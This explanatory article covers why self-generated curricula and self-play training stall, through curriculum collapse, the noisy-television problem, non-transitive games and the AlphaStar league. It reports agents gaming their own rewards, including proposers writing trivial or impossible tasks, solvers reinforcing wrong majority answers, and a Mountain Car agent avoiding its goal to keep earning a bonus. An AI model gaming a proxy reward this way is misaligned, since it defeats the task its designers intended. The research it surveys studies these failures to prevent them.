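# When self-generated curricula and self-play training stop teaching anything new

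## What does it mean for a learner to make its own curriculum, and for that curriculum to collapse?

A self-generated curriculum is a sequence of training tasks, opponents or goals that a machine-learning system produces for itself while it learns. Usually, people assemble the training material in advance, such as labelled photographs or exam problems with answers. In 1959 Arthur Samuel described a checkers program that learned by playing itself, and since about 2025 researchers have applied the same idea to language models that write mathematics and programming problems and then try to solve them. The curriculum collapses when the system keeps running and scoring well by its own measure, but its material no longer improves it or even makes it worse.

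*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) gives supply as the main reason for a learner to make its own training material, since good human-written text is running short and human labels cost money. Another reason is difficulty. Once a learner can solve every problem in a fixed set, it has nothing left to learn from them, and the hardest ones may be useless at the start. Material that the learner makes for itself can, in principle, get harder as fast as the learner improves.

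Such systems take three broad forms. In the first, an agent (a program that acts in an environment, such as a video game) earns part of its reward for novelty. It in effect sets its own goals, because it gets points for entering a room it has not visited or meeting something it failed to predict, whether or not the game's own score goes up.

*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2024) defines self-play as a learner's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. The learner always has an opponent of equal strength available, and that opponent improves whenever the learner does. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, became superhuman this way without studying human games.

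Language models mostly use a division of labour. A proposer creates tasks, a solver attempts them and trains on them, and a verifier decides whether an answer is right. (Papers also call the proposer a challenger, conjecturer, questioner or teacher.) The verifier can be a program, a proof checker, another model or a vote. Absolute Zero and R-Zero, two systems from 2025 that start without any human-written tasks, are well-known examples. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, lay out one round of such a loop:

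1. The proposer writes a short Python program and an input for it.
2. A Python interpreter runs the program and records the output.
3. A gate, meaning a filter on generated tasks, admits the task to the training data only if the program ran and gave the same output twice.
4. The solver sees the program and the input, and has to predict the output.
5. An update changes the model according to how the proposer and the solver did.

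In this set-up, as in others of its family, the proposer and the solver are one model working from two different prompts.

### Rewards and updates

All of this uses reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial, error and reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that starts by switching a heater on and off at random. It earns a reward of 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that turns a temperature into an action, and the thermostat learns by changing that rule so that actions that led to reward become more likely. A language model's policy is the probability it gives to each possible response to a prompt. The reward is a number for the whole response, often 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

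Entropy measures how spread out a model's responses are. If p(x) is the probability of response x, the entropy is H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). A model that gives four different answers to a question equally often has an entropy of 2 bits, and a model that always gives the same answer has an entropy of 0. In an entropy collapse, training narrows the distribution until the model gives almost the same output every time. The model then has hardly any chance of producing a better answer and being rewarded for it.

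The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two models' outputs are:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

The KL divergence of P from Q is zero when both models give every response the same probability, and it becomes large when P often produces responses that Q would hardly ever produce. Suppose a model used to answer yes and no equally often and, after training, answers yes nine times in ten. The divergence of the new model from the old one is 0.53 bits, but the divergence of the old from the new is 0.74, so KL divergence is a distance only in a loose sense. As one form of anchoring, developers commonly subtract a multiple β of the divergence from the reward, with the starting model as the fixed reference. As Lambert explains, a larger β keeps the model closer to where it began. Some developers also add a bonus for entropy to keep the model exploring. The penalty and the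 bonus both need tuning. According to *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (2025), they limit learning if they are too strong and let the policy drift if they are too weak.

Many proposer–solver systems compute their updates by comparing answers within a group, a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced under the name group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, and each answer gets credit relative to the others:

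advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of five answers to one mathematics problem, three right and two wrong. The mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation about 0.49, so each right answer has an advantage of +0.82 and each wrong one −1.22. The update makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less so.

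If all five answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The same thing happens if all five are right. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that such a group adds almost nothing to the update. Whether a task can teach the solver anything therefore depends on its pass rate, which is the share of the solver's attempts that the verifier judges correct. For a pass rate p and right-or-wrong rewards, the variance within the group is p(1 − p), which is largest at one half and zero at 0 and 1. This explains the strategy, which *CompassPlay* (2026) describes as common, of favouring tasks near the edge of the solver's current ability. But a task with a pass rate of one half may still teach nothing, as when the solver has to guess the result of a coin toss.

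### Collapse, plateau, forgetting and overfitting

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran R-Zero for fifteen rounds on a small language model and tested it after each round on problems outside its training data. Accuracy peaked at round 4, and the real decline set in at round 9. Between those rounds was a plateau, where performance stopped rising but did not fall. The later decline was a collapse because the loop was still writing problems and updating the model on them. Wang and colleagues also tracked four quantities that developers use as warning signs: the variance of the rewards, the entropy of the policy and two measures of how varied the generated text is. All four went up and down over the run, and none signalled the decline.

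A plateau does not have to end that way, because it may only mean that the model has reached the limit of its size or of the kind of task on offer. Further training then only wastes computing time. Yu and colleagues show an ambiguous case in which two mathematics models trained on their own answers. By the third iteration, the smaller model's average score had risen from 37.1 to 40.3 and the larger one's from 45.3 to 50.6. Further iterations helped very little or did slight harm.

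Forgetting is the loss of something the model could already do. It can happen while the average score rises, and it happens with human-made data too. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) counted it problem by problem. They put a language model through three rounds of self-training and compared it with a frozen copy that took the same tests without training. They used 1,163 mathematics problems, chosen because the model was neither sure to solve them nor sure to fail. After self-training, the model failed between 88 and 106 problems that it had solved before. The frozen copy appeared to lose 8, but only because its answers varied randomly. The comparison is needed because this variation can look like forgetting or learning. On a different set of 200 problems, with a single answer taken for each, the frozen copy seemed to have lost nine and gained six.

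Ordinary overfitting requires a fixed training set. The learner memorises the particulars of that set, and the gap between its score there and its score on new examples of the same kind grows, so the standard check is to test it on held-out examples. In a self-generated curriculum, the training set changes as the learner does. Held-out tasks from the proposer have drifted as far as the training tasks, so a solver can do equally well on both while getting worse at mathematics.

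### Five end states

If a proposer earned reward whenever the solver succeeded, it would soon write only trivial tasks, such as 7 + 5, and the solver would pass all of them. A better-designed reward makes this less likely but does not rule it out. Yu and colleagues describe proposers that sample more and more from areas the solver has already mastered, with high pass rates and shrinking gains.

If the reward is reversed, so that the proposer gains when the solver fails, the danger is that it will propose impossible or random tasks. For example, it could write a program that prints a random number and ask the solver to predict it, which no amount of training would make possible. Pu and colleagues saw something similar when they removed the gate from their loop. The proposer wrote programs whose output depended on Python's internal randomisation or on how a computer displays decimals. The solver's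 accuracy fell from about 14 per cent before training to below 1 per cent, even in runs where the interpreter supplied the reference answers.

Repeated tasks are harder to spot. A proposer might write a problem about two trains leaving two towns at 60 and 80 kilometres an hour, then one about two ships leaving two ports, then one about two cyclists setting out from two villages. Each problem is solvable, fairly hard and worded differently, but the same equation solves them all. Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, calls this kind of narrowing curriculum collapse. Mishra argues that a reward for the right difficulty doesn't push the proposer to cover the breadth of a subject, so the proposer converges on a few familiar problem types that reliably earn the reward.

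Cycling through strategies is a problem specific to self-play. In a hypothetical war game, an early attack beats a player who is building up an economy, a strong economy beats heavy defences, and heavy defences beat an early attack. An agent that trains only against its latest version learns to attack, then to defend, then to build, then to attack again. Each version beats the one before it but is no stronger than the version three steps back. Game theorists call such a game non-transitive, and Zhang and colleagues give rock-paper-scissors as the classical case.

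A solver can learn to agree with itself on wrong answers when there is no answer key and training uses the majority answer among its own samples instead. This answer is a pseudo-label, meaning it counts as correct only because the model produced it, and samples that match it receive a self-agreement reward. Suppose the solver multiplies 17 by 24 sixteen times and gets 418 nine times and 408, the correct product, seven times. The nine wrong samples receive the reward, so 418 comes up more often after the update, and a few rounds later the solver gives it every time.

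One of these conditions can cause another. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), one training method made the solver's entropy collapse, and the pass rates then clustered at 0 and 1. A solver that gives the same answer on every attempt gets a problem either always right or always wrong, so the proposer can find hardly any problems of medium difficulty.

### Why the reward gives no warning

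The system's own reward need not fall in any of these cases, because it measures one part of the system against another. A self-play agent's win rate compares it with copies of itself, a proposer's reward compares its tasks with the solver's present ability, and a self-agreement reward compares the solver's answers with one another. If both sides of the comparison change together, the reward stays the same.

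Pu and colleagues measured how far the reward can diverge from accuracy. They scored each of sixteen answers by the share of the group that matched it, so the reward reached 1 when all sixteen agreed. With the gate off, the difference between this reward and true accuracy rose to about 1.0, the largest value possible, within roughly 200 training steps. By then the solver's sixteen answers nearly always agreed but were almost never right. The solver also could not recover, because sixteen identical answers all have an advantage of zero and give the update no signal. Ambiguous tasks were earning more reward than clean ones by that point, because the answers agreed most easily on them.

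The obvious remedy is to ground the reward in a signal from outside the learner, such as the output of a program that was actually run. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, summarizes the research as showing that collapse is the default whenever either the gate or the reward's grounding fails. Pu and colleagues' own results are less sweeping. With the gate in place, a solver rewarded only for agreeing with itself still reached 67 per cent accuracy. In a toy language where every program has exactly one definite output, solvers with a grounded reward but no gate stayed about where they had started.

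A healthy loop can also be described formally. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) call a system open-ended, from an observer's perspective, if what it produces is both novel and learnable. The observer's expected error in predicting item T after studying the items up to time t is ℓ(t, T). Novelty requires that for every T there is a later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T), so there is always a later item that is less predictable. Learnability requires that ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) whenever t′ comes after t, so more study always reduces the error. The endless train problems fail the novelty requirement, while a stream that keeps changing arbitrarily isn't learnable because its past items don't help predict later ones.

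When a system improves itself using its own judgement of its output, Hughes and colleagues call the observer a proxy, because it no longer sits outside the system. They count AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, as an example, so a loop without an outside judge can evidently work. But the rules of Go determine who has won however far the two copies playing each other have drifted, and a solver that votes on its own answers has no equivalent to those rules.

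## Why does a reward for surprise lead agents to watch random noise?

A curious agent can check its predictions against the environment, but it can still get stuck. The usual curiosity reward is for wrong predictions, so the agent can keep getting it from things that stay unpredictable however long it studies them. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem, after an imagined agent that watches a screen of static forever.

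### Why the reward never runs out

The agent carries a model that predicts the next observation x′ from the current observation x and the action a. In the version tested by Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, the reward is the model's surprise at what actually comes next:

r = −log p(x′ | x, a)

The reward is zero if the model gave x′ a probability of 1, and 3 bits (using base-2 logarithms) if it gave x′ a probability of 1/8. The model trains on whatever the agent sees, so a familiar place yields less and less reward, and the agent has to go elsewhere to get more.

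This works only while training can bring the error down. Suppose that x′ is random and the model is perfect, so that it gives each outcome its true probability. The average reward is then

E[r] = −Σ p(x′) log p(x′) = H

which is the entropy of the source. More training cannot lower it, since the model has nothing left to correct. Burda and colleagues conclude that the agent will seek out whatever has the highest entropy. They add that a weak model, or an incomplete view of the environment, can cause the same trouble without any true randomness.

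Suppose a screen shows one of eight pictures, all equally likely. An agent that already knows the odds still gets 3 bits of surprise from each picture. A nearby corridor has a fixed but unfamiliar layout. Its surprise is 10 bits on the first visit and falls by 1 bit with each visit, so after ten visits the agent can predict all of it. A learning-progress reward is based on the fall in error instead of the error itself.

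| Visit | Corridor, paid for error | Screen, paid for error | Corridor, paid for progress | Screen, paid for progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 11 and after | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total over 100 visits | 55 | 300 | 10 | 0 |

When the agent is rewarded for prediction error, it prefers the corridor for the first seven visits and the screen from the ninth onwards. If it is rewarded for learning progress instead, it never has a reason to watch the screen.

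Better training would not stop agents from watching noise. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, prove this for an imaginary machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes. One tells it whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display goes dark. The other keeps the display producing random digits and colours, whose probabilities the agent already knows. Under any fixed discount that makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones, the policies that earn the most surprise are exactly those that choose the random display.

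### The television in the maze

Burda and colleagues first ran curious agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, without showing them the score. One version of the agent outscored random play in 75 per cent of the Atari games, and an agent in *Super Mario Bros.* found 11 levels. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity may have raised scores because game designers place new sights along the path to success. They did not see the television problem in these games and built an environment to test for it.

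Burda and colleagues trained agents in a maze of nine rooms, with a reward of 1 for reaching the room farthest from the start. Agents trained on that reward alone never found the goal, while agents with curiosity added typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents learned to reach the goal consistently after much longer training. The agent could now create randomness by changing the channel, which earned it curiosity reward without going anywhere.

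### Filtering out the noise

One remedy, which Burda and colleagues had already included in their maze test, is to ignore whatever the agent does not control. A network predicts, from two successive observations, which action the agent took between them. It needs to represent only what the actions affect, so its features leave out clouds drifting past a window. The curiosity reward is then the error in predicting these inverse-dynamics features instead of the raw image. The method fails with the remote control because the agent's actions change the picture. The features may also leave out important things that the agent cannot immediately affect.

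*Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) describes a natural trap of this kind in *Bank Heist*, an Atari game in which a getaway car robs banks in a maze. Leaving the maze and coming back moves the banks at random. An agent with inverse-dynamics features kept going in and out, dropping dynamite whose explosions it couldn't predict either. Its score went up because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, so judged by score it would have seemed to be exploring well, even though the car covered less and less of the maze.

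Random network distillation, also from 2018, does not predict the future. It trains one network to match the output of another, whose weights are random and fixed, on the observations the agent meets. The reward is the difference between the two outputs. The correct output for each picture never changes, so a television with ten channels soon yields little reward. But static hardly ever repeats a picture, so it can keep yielding reward. Mavor-Parker and colleagues gave agents in two video games an extra action that replaced the next frame with a random photograph, and agents trained with random network distillation were drawn to it. The researchers attributed this to the large number of new pictures available.

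Ensemble disagreement trains several models on the same experience and rewards the agent for the variance among their predictions. *World Models* (2026), a survey, explains that disagreement stands in for epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance, and no amount of data removes it. Given enough examples of a random screen, all the models predict the same average picture, so they stop disagreeing even though they are all still wrong. The method needs computing time for several models, and it can take a great many examples before they agree.

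Le, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Surprise*, tried both methods in a harder maze, where the agent carries the television and can look at fresh white noise at any moment. Neither did better than the same agent without curiosity. Their own method adds a memory of past surprises and rewards the agent only for surprises that the memory fails to reconstruct. Adding it to random network distillation brought the average score to 0.9, compared with 0.85 without curiosity. The noise still earned more curiosity reward than the walls or the goal, but by a smaller margin than before.

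Mavor-Parker and colleagues subtract the noise directly. Their model outputs a predicted observation x̂′ and also the variance σ̂² that it expects around that prediction. The reward, averaged over the pixels, is

r = (x′ − x̂′)² − η σ̂²

where η sets how much the noise counts. In front of a television the model learns to expect a large variance, and the two terms roughly cancel. In small grid mazes, a television that crippled ordinary curiosity hardly affected these agents. But nothing guarantees that the estimated variance contains only noise, and any learnable error that ends up in it no longer earns a reward. The estimate is also least reliable in unfamiliar territory, where an explorer most needs it.

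### Paying for progress

In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed both the prediction-error reward and its main alternative, a reward for reducing that error. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) gives the first as e(θ), the error of a model with parameters θ on the latest observation, and the second as e(θ) − e(θ⁺), where θ⁺ is the parameters after one training step on that observation. Frédéric Kaplan and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer took up the idea of rewarding a falling error in 2007. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), which Schmidhuber co-wrote, describes the switch to the second reward as a shift from what surprises the agent to what it is coming to understand.

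The fall in error is hard to measure because the difference between two errors on one random picture is mostly random. Bhaskara and Wang tested this on a grid of 900 cells, each showing a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. Each cell in one half of the grid kept its own pattern, while cells in the other half showed a new random pattern on every visit. The agents started in the random half and took 35,000 steps. Bhaskara and Wang then measured how well each agent's model predicted the fixed patterns. A model that predicts 0.5 for every pixel has an error of 7.07.

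The agent rewarded for prediction error ended at 7.11, so it had learned almost nothing about the fixed half. The agent rewarded for one-step progress did far better, at 2.94, but still worse than an agent that moved at random, which ended at 2.35. Random network distillation ended at 2.22 when its networks received only the agent's position and at 6.84 when they received the pattern.

Error can also be a poor measure of learning. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) points out that a reward based on the change in error is zero when the error plateaus and negative when it rises, even if the model is still learning. Progress can also be worthless, and an agent rewarded for it can stay busy with an endless supply of dull but learnable tasks.

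### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, deal with the measurement problem by comparing the current error with an average instead of a single earlier error. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, works as follows:

1. A dynamics model predicts the next observation. Its error ε is the logarithm of the mean squared difference between the prediction and what happened.
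2. A queue of fixed length stores recent observations and actions, together with the errors the model made on them.
3. A second network, the error model g, learns from the queue to predict the size of the error. Both networks update every N steps. The queue holds errors from before the latest update, so g estimates how wrong the previous version of the dynamics model would have been on average.
4. The curiosity reward is r = g(x, a) − ε. The agent adds a multiple of it to the task's own reward, and it counts as zero until the queue is full.

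When the agent watches static, the old and new errors are equal on average, so the reward averages zero. In a corridor that the model is still learning, the new error is smaller than the error g predicts, so the agent gets a positive reward.

Hou and colleagues also relate the reward r to information gain (IG), defined as the KL divergence of the agent's beliefs about its model after seeing the data from its beliefs before. They prove that r ≥ IG/c, where c is a positive constant, and that the reward is zero when the gain is zero. If the agent instead kept one old model and compared errors on the same observation, the reward could be negative even though the agent had learned something. The proof assumes independent, normally distributed noise. It gives a lower bound on the reward but no upper bound, so it alone does not show that more learning always brings a larger reward, although Hou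 and colleagues call the reward a monotone indicator of information gain.

Their first test used pairs of handwritten digits, where a 0 led to the same image again and a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The rewards for both kinds of pair reached zero after about 150 training steps, compared with about 400 for Mavor-Parker and colleagues' subtraction method. A method that rewards distance from remembered states never stopped giving higher rewards to the random pairs.

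The next test was a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit. Learning Progress Monitoring reached 1,434 of them when one wall showed random pixels and 1,340 when standing idle brought up a random photograph, more than any other method in both cases. Without noise, the memory-based method reached the most places, 1,276, which was about seven more than the next-best method.

The comparison was less favorable in a continuous version of *Mountain Car*, in which a car has to build up speed to leave a valley. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and returned a random observation. The table shows the share of possible positions and speeds that the car visited under each of five of the seven methods.

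| Method | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Subtracting estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Learning Progress Monitoring's performance fell the least when noise was added, but without noise it came fifth of the seven. Its lead over the ensemble in the noisy version is uncertain, since there were only five runs and its results had a standard deviation of 14.6 points.

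Learning Progress Monitoring came first in four of six comparisons on Atari games. In a version of *Space Invaders* that showed random photographs when the agent idled, it lost 3.9 per cent of its score, while the method that had done best on the ordinary version lost its entire score. Learning Progress Monitoring also began to score in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with very rare rewards, within 20 million steps, while the other methods needed at least 40 million.

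Bhaskara and Wang's own method from 2026 also learns an expected error, but it estimates the error that will remain once the model has learned all it can. A second network, the critic, trains on the error left after each update, and the reward is the current error minus the critic's estimate. If the estimate for a random cell is too low, the agent keeps returning there, which gives the critic the data to correct it. By step 400, the critic's estimates for the random cells were within 5 per cent of the true noise level. The agent's final error on the fixed patterns was 1.86, close to the 1.74 of an agent given the noise level in advance. Bhaskara and Wang have tried the method only on this grid and did not compare it with ensembles or Learning Progress Monitoring.

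Language models raise a further difficulty because they can learn in context, meaning from the text in front of them without any change to their parameters. Measuring progress requires testing the improved model on something it has already seen, and *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) shows that an in-context learner's prediction errors cannot in general provide that test. The errors can still be used to measure improvement on later observations, which may be an adequate substitute. Amayuelas and colleagues object to another shortcut, a curiosity bonus for responses that the model itself finds improbable. A model can be uncertain about its own wording for reasons unrelated to what it knows about the world, so an ambiguous question can keep earning the bonus, much as static does for a game agent.

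### The dark room

To keep the agent away from the television, a designer might reverse the sign and reward correct predictions, with r = log p(x′ | x, a). The highest possible reward is then zero, which the agent gets when it predicts an outcome with certainty. In the earlier example, the agent loses 3 bits every time it looks at the screen, and a total of 55 bits in the corridor before the penalty there falls to zero. A blank wall carries no penalty from the start, so the agent stays in front of it. This is the dark-room problem, which is also an objection to the theory that brains work by minimising surprise, because the theory seems to imply that animals should shut themselves in dark, empty rooms.

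Karl Friston, a neuroscientist closely associated with that theory, has replied that surprise depends on what a creature expects. An animal that expects to be fed and warm would find slow starvation in the dark very surprising. This may answer the objection for animals, because evolution has shaped their expectations, but the designer of an artificial agent has to build them in.

*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) defends penalizing surprise in some environments. The penalty gives the agent useful advance knowledge where unpredictable things tend to be dangerous, but in a safe environment it only keeps the agent from exploring.

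An agent rewarded for information gain has no incentive to watch either the wall or the television. The expected gain from an observation is its total uncertainty minus the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew exactly how the environment worked. This is 0 − 0 = 0 for the wall, 3 − 3 = 0 for the television, and 10 − 0 = 10 for the unexplored corridor. Viteri and colleagues prove that if the agent considers finitely many possible environments and gives each a nonzero probability, the policies with the greatest total gain are the ones that explore completely, wherever complete exploration is possible.

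The alarm machine, whose alarm has infinitely many possible delays, shows why the number of environments matters. With discounting, information gain still favours the inspection. Without discounting, every policy earns the same total of 2 bits, because an agent that only waits also becomes almost sure in the end. Hou and colleagues note that information gain also takes a lot of computation, and it is hard to scale up to images.

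Lidayan and colleagues propose rewarding an agent for improving on its own record. Their bonus is γφ(now) − φ(before), where γ is the discount on future rewards and φ is a bounded score that never falls, such as the best accuracy the model has reached so far on a fixed set of examples. Staring at a wall does not raise φ, and watching a television cannot raise it for ever because φ is bounded. In *Mountain Car*, an agent whose bonus was the car's distance from the valley floor learned to avoid the goal so that it could keep collecting the bonus. When the bonus was for new record distances, the agent reached the goal sooner than it did without a bonus. They prove that bonuses of this form eventually stop distorting the agent's choice of policy. Once φ stops rising, however, only the task's own reward favours one action over another, so an agent without a task has no reason left to explore.

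## Why can an agent that trains against itself keep changing without getting stronger?

Self-play relies on the assumption that an agent that can beat its latest copy can also beat all the earlier ones. If so, a series of small wins adds up to a much stronger player. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that the assumption holds only in transitive games. In other games, an agent can get better against one opponent while getting worse against another.

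Let φ(v, w) be the result of agent v against agent w, with a positive number for a win. A game is transitive if every agent has a rating f such that

φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

Suppose three successive versions of an agent have ratings of 1, 3 and 6, and the difference between two ratings is the margin of victory. The second version beats the first by 2 and the third beats the second by 3, so the third must beat the first by 5. Rock-paper-scissors can't be rated this way. Scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, so scissors would need a higher rating than rock, but it loses to rock.

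### Six steps of rock-paper-scissors

Suppose one learner starts with rock and always switches to the best reply to its latest move. Another learner uses fictitious play, which George Brown published in 1951, and makes the best reply to all its earlier moves. It scores each option by the number of earlier moves it would beat minus the number it would lose to. If options tie for the best score, it switches to one that differs from its latest move.

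| Step | Reply to the latest move | Earlier moves on record (rock, paper, scissors) | Reply to the whole record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Rock | none | Rock |
| 1 | Paper | 1, 0, 0 | Paper |
| 2 | Scissors | 1, 1, 0 | Paper |
| 3 | Rock | 1, 2, 0 | Scissors |
| 4 | Paper | 1, 2, 1 | Scissors |
| 5 | Scissors | 1, 2, 2 | Scissors |
| 6 | Rock | 1, 2, 3 | Rock |

The first learner beats its predecessor at every step but returns to rock every three steps. After 30 moves, the second learner has played rock 10 times, paper 11 times and scissors 9 times, and after 300 moves the counts are 100, 101 and 99. Its average play approaches one third each, which is the game's Nash equilibrium, a mixture that no opponent can beat on average. Its individual moves keep changing, so a developer who uses fictitious play has to keep the average and not just the latest strategy.

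The first learner also plays each move a third of the time on average, but this matches the equilibrium only because all three wins count the same. If a win with rock earned two points instead of one, the equilibrium would be a quarter rock, half paper and a quarter scissors, and fictitious play would approach it. The first learner would still cycle through the three moves equally, so an opponent that always played rock would gain an average of a third of a point per game.

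Fictitious play reaches an equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. This guarantee does not cover cooperative games or the seven-player game Diplomacy, where agents can also settle on habits that human partners do not share.

### Transitive and cyclic parts

Most games lie between these extremes. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric two-player zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the cyclic part, each agent's wins and losses cancel out over all possible opponents.

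Suppose three agents, A, B and C, have ratings of 1, 0 and −1. On ratings alone, A would beat B by 1, B would beat C by 1, and A would beat C by 2. Suppose the game also has a cyclic part in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 3. In the combined game, A beats B by 4 and B beats C by 4, but C beats A by 1. An agent that starts as A and trains against its latest copy will turn into C, the only agent that beats A, even though C is the weakest on average. If the cyclic part were worth 1 instead of 3, A would beat both B and C, and the agent would stay as A.

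*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that cycles are most common at middling levels of skill. The top's height stands for overall skill, and its width for the number of cycles at that level. The bottom is narrow because few strategies lose to everyone. The middle is wide because many styles of play each counter some of the others. Style matters less among the strongest players, so the upper end is narrow too.

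Part of the evidence is a proof that some games contain very long cycles of strategies. Suppose each player can send the other n bits of information through its moves while a win and a loss are both still possible. The players can then tell each other which of 2ⁿ strategies they are following and play out a result fixed in advance for that pair. This allows any pattern of wins and losses among the 2ⁿ strategies, including a single cycle through all of them. Noughts and crosses allows 5.58 bits, enough for a cycle of 47 strategies, and Go allows at least 1,000 bits, enough for a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

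These strategies are weak, and people would hardly ever play them. The proof also does not show that cycles become rarer as strategies get stronger, as Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge. Their evidence for that is an analysis of nine real games, in which they found the expected spinning-top shape, widest at middling skill. They also prove that training against a population of fixed size works in a simplified game made of layers, where every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy below it. The population must have at least as many members as there are strategies in the lowest layer that any member occupies. An agent therefore needs the most opponents at middling skill, where the layers are largest.

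### Training against past versions

The simplest remedy is to keep old copies of the agent and have it play against them too. In *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026), the agent plays each episode against a single opponent, which is its latest copy with probability p and otherwise a randomly chosen older copy. Raising p keeps the opponents strong but makes them less varied.

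Fictitious self-play adapts Brown's procedure to agents that learn. It trains an approximate best response to an equal mixture of all earlier versions. This protects against cycles, but after many rounds most of those versions are too weak for the agent to learn anything from them. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) reports that, in this card game, playing only the current version worked slightly better than sampling old ones. The training budget was small, and games against old versions used part of it on mistakes that the agent had already learned to exploit.

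Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) choose the mixture more carefully. One version works as follows:

1. Play every agent in the population against every other and record the results in a payoff table.
2. Calculate the Nash equilibrium of that table, which gives each agent a weight.
3. Train a new agent to beat opponents drawn according to those weights.
4. Add the new agent to the population and repeat.

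In rock-paper-scissors, if the population contains only rock, the next agent plays paper. The equilibrium between rock and paper puts all the weight on paper, so the next agent plays scissors. With all three in the population, the equilibrium plays each one third of the time. No strategy beats that mix on average, so the procedure stops.

Balduzzi and colleagues tested this method on two games in which players divide limited resources between several contests, and it did far better than plain self-play. An equal mixture of past agents did about as well as the equilibrium weights, so most of the benefit in these games seems to have come from having a population. Their own variant, which encourages each agent to develop its strengths and ignore its weaknesses, did better than both the equal mixture and the equilibrium weights.

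### The AlphaStar league

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game *StarCraft II*, used a more elaborate population. Players of *StarCraft II* act at the same time and see only part of the map, and many strategies counter one another. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe a league of current agents and frozen past ones. The chance that agent A plays a past opponent B is proportional to a weight based on x, the share of games that A wins against B:

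- (1 − x)ᵖ favours the opponents that A finds hardest, more strongly as p increases.
- x(1 − x) favours opponents of about the same strength as A.

Suppose A wins 90, 50 and 10 per cent of its games against three opponents, and p is 2. With the first weighting, A plays them in 1, 23 and 76 per cent of its games, respectively. With the second, it plays them in 21, 58 and 21 per cent. The second weighting has the same form as the variance of right-or-wrong rewards, so it favours the opponents against whom A's results are least certain.

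The league trained three kinds of agent:

- **Main agents** played 35 per cent of their games against current main agents and 50 per cent against past players of all kinds. The rest were against past exploiters and opponents they had forgotten how to beat.
- **Main exploiters** looked for weaknesses in the main agents. Once one of them beat all three main agents in more than 70 per cent of games, or ran out of time, a frozen copy joined the league. The exploiter then started again from a network that had learned by imitating human games.
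- **League exploiters** looked for strategies that nobody in the league could beat. They also restarted from time to time.

An exploiter's job is to beat the main agents through a weakness often enough that they learn to fix it, so it does not have to be a good all-round player. Zhang and colleagues note that the extra agents greatly increase the computation needed. The full league had three main agents, three main exploiters and six league exploiters, and it produced almost 900 frozen players over 44 days. The finished program ranked above 99.8 per cent of human players.

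Vinyals and colleagues tested parts of the design in a smaller set-up with one map and one of the game's three races. Their first set of tests compared ways of choosing opponents for main agents. Elo measures overall strength, and the last column shows the lowest win rate against any past version, averaged over time.

| Opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
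| Past versions, weighted by difficulty | 1,273 | 70% |
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half latest, half weighted past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

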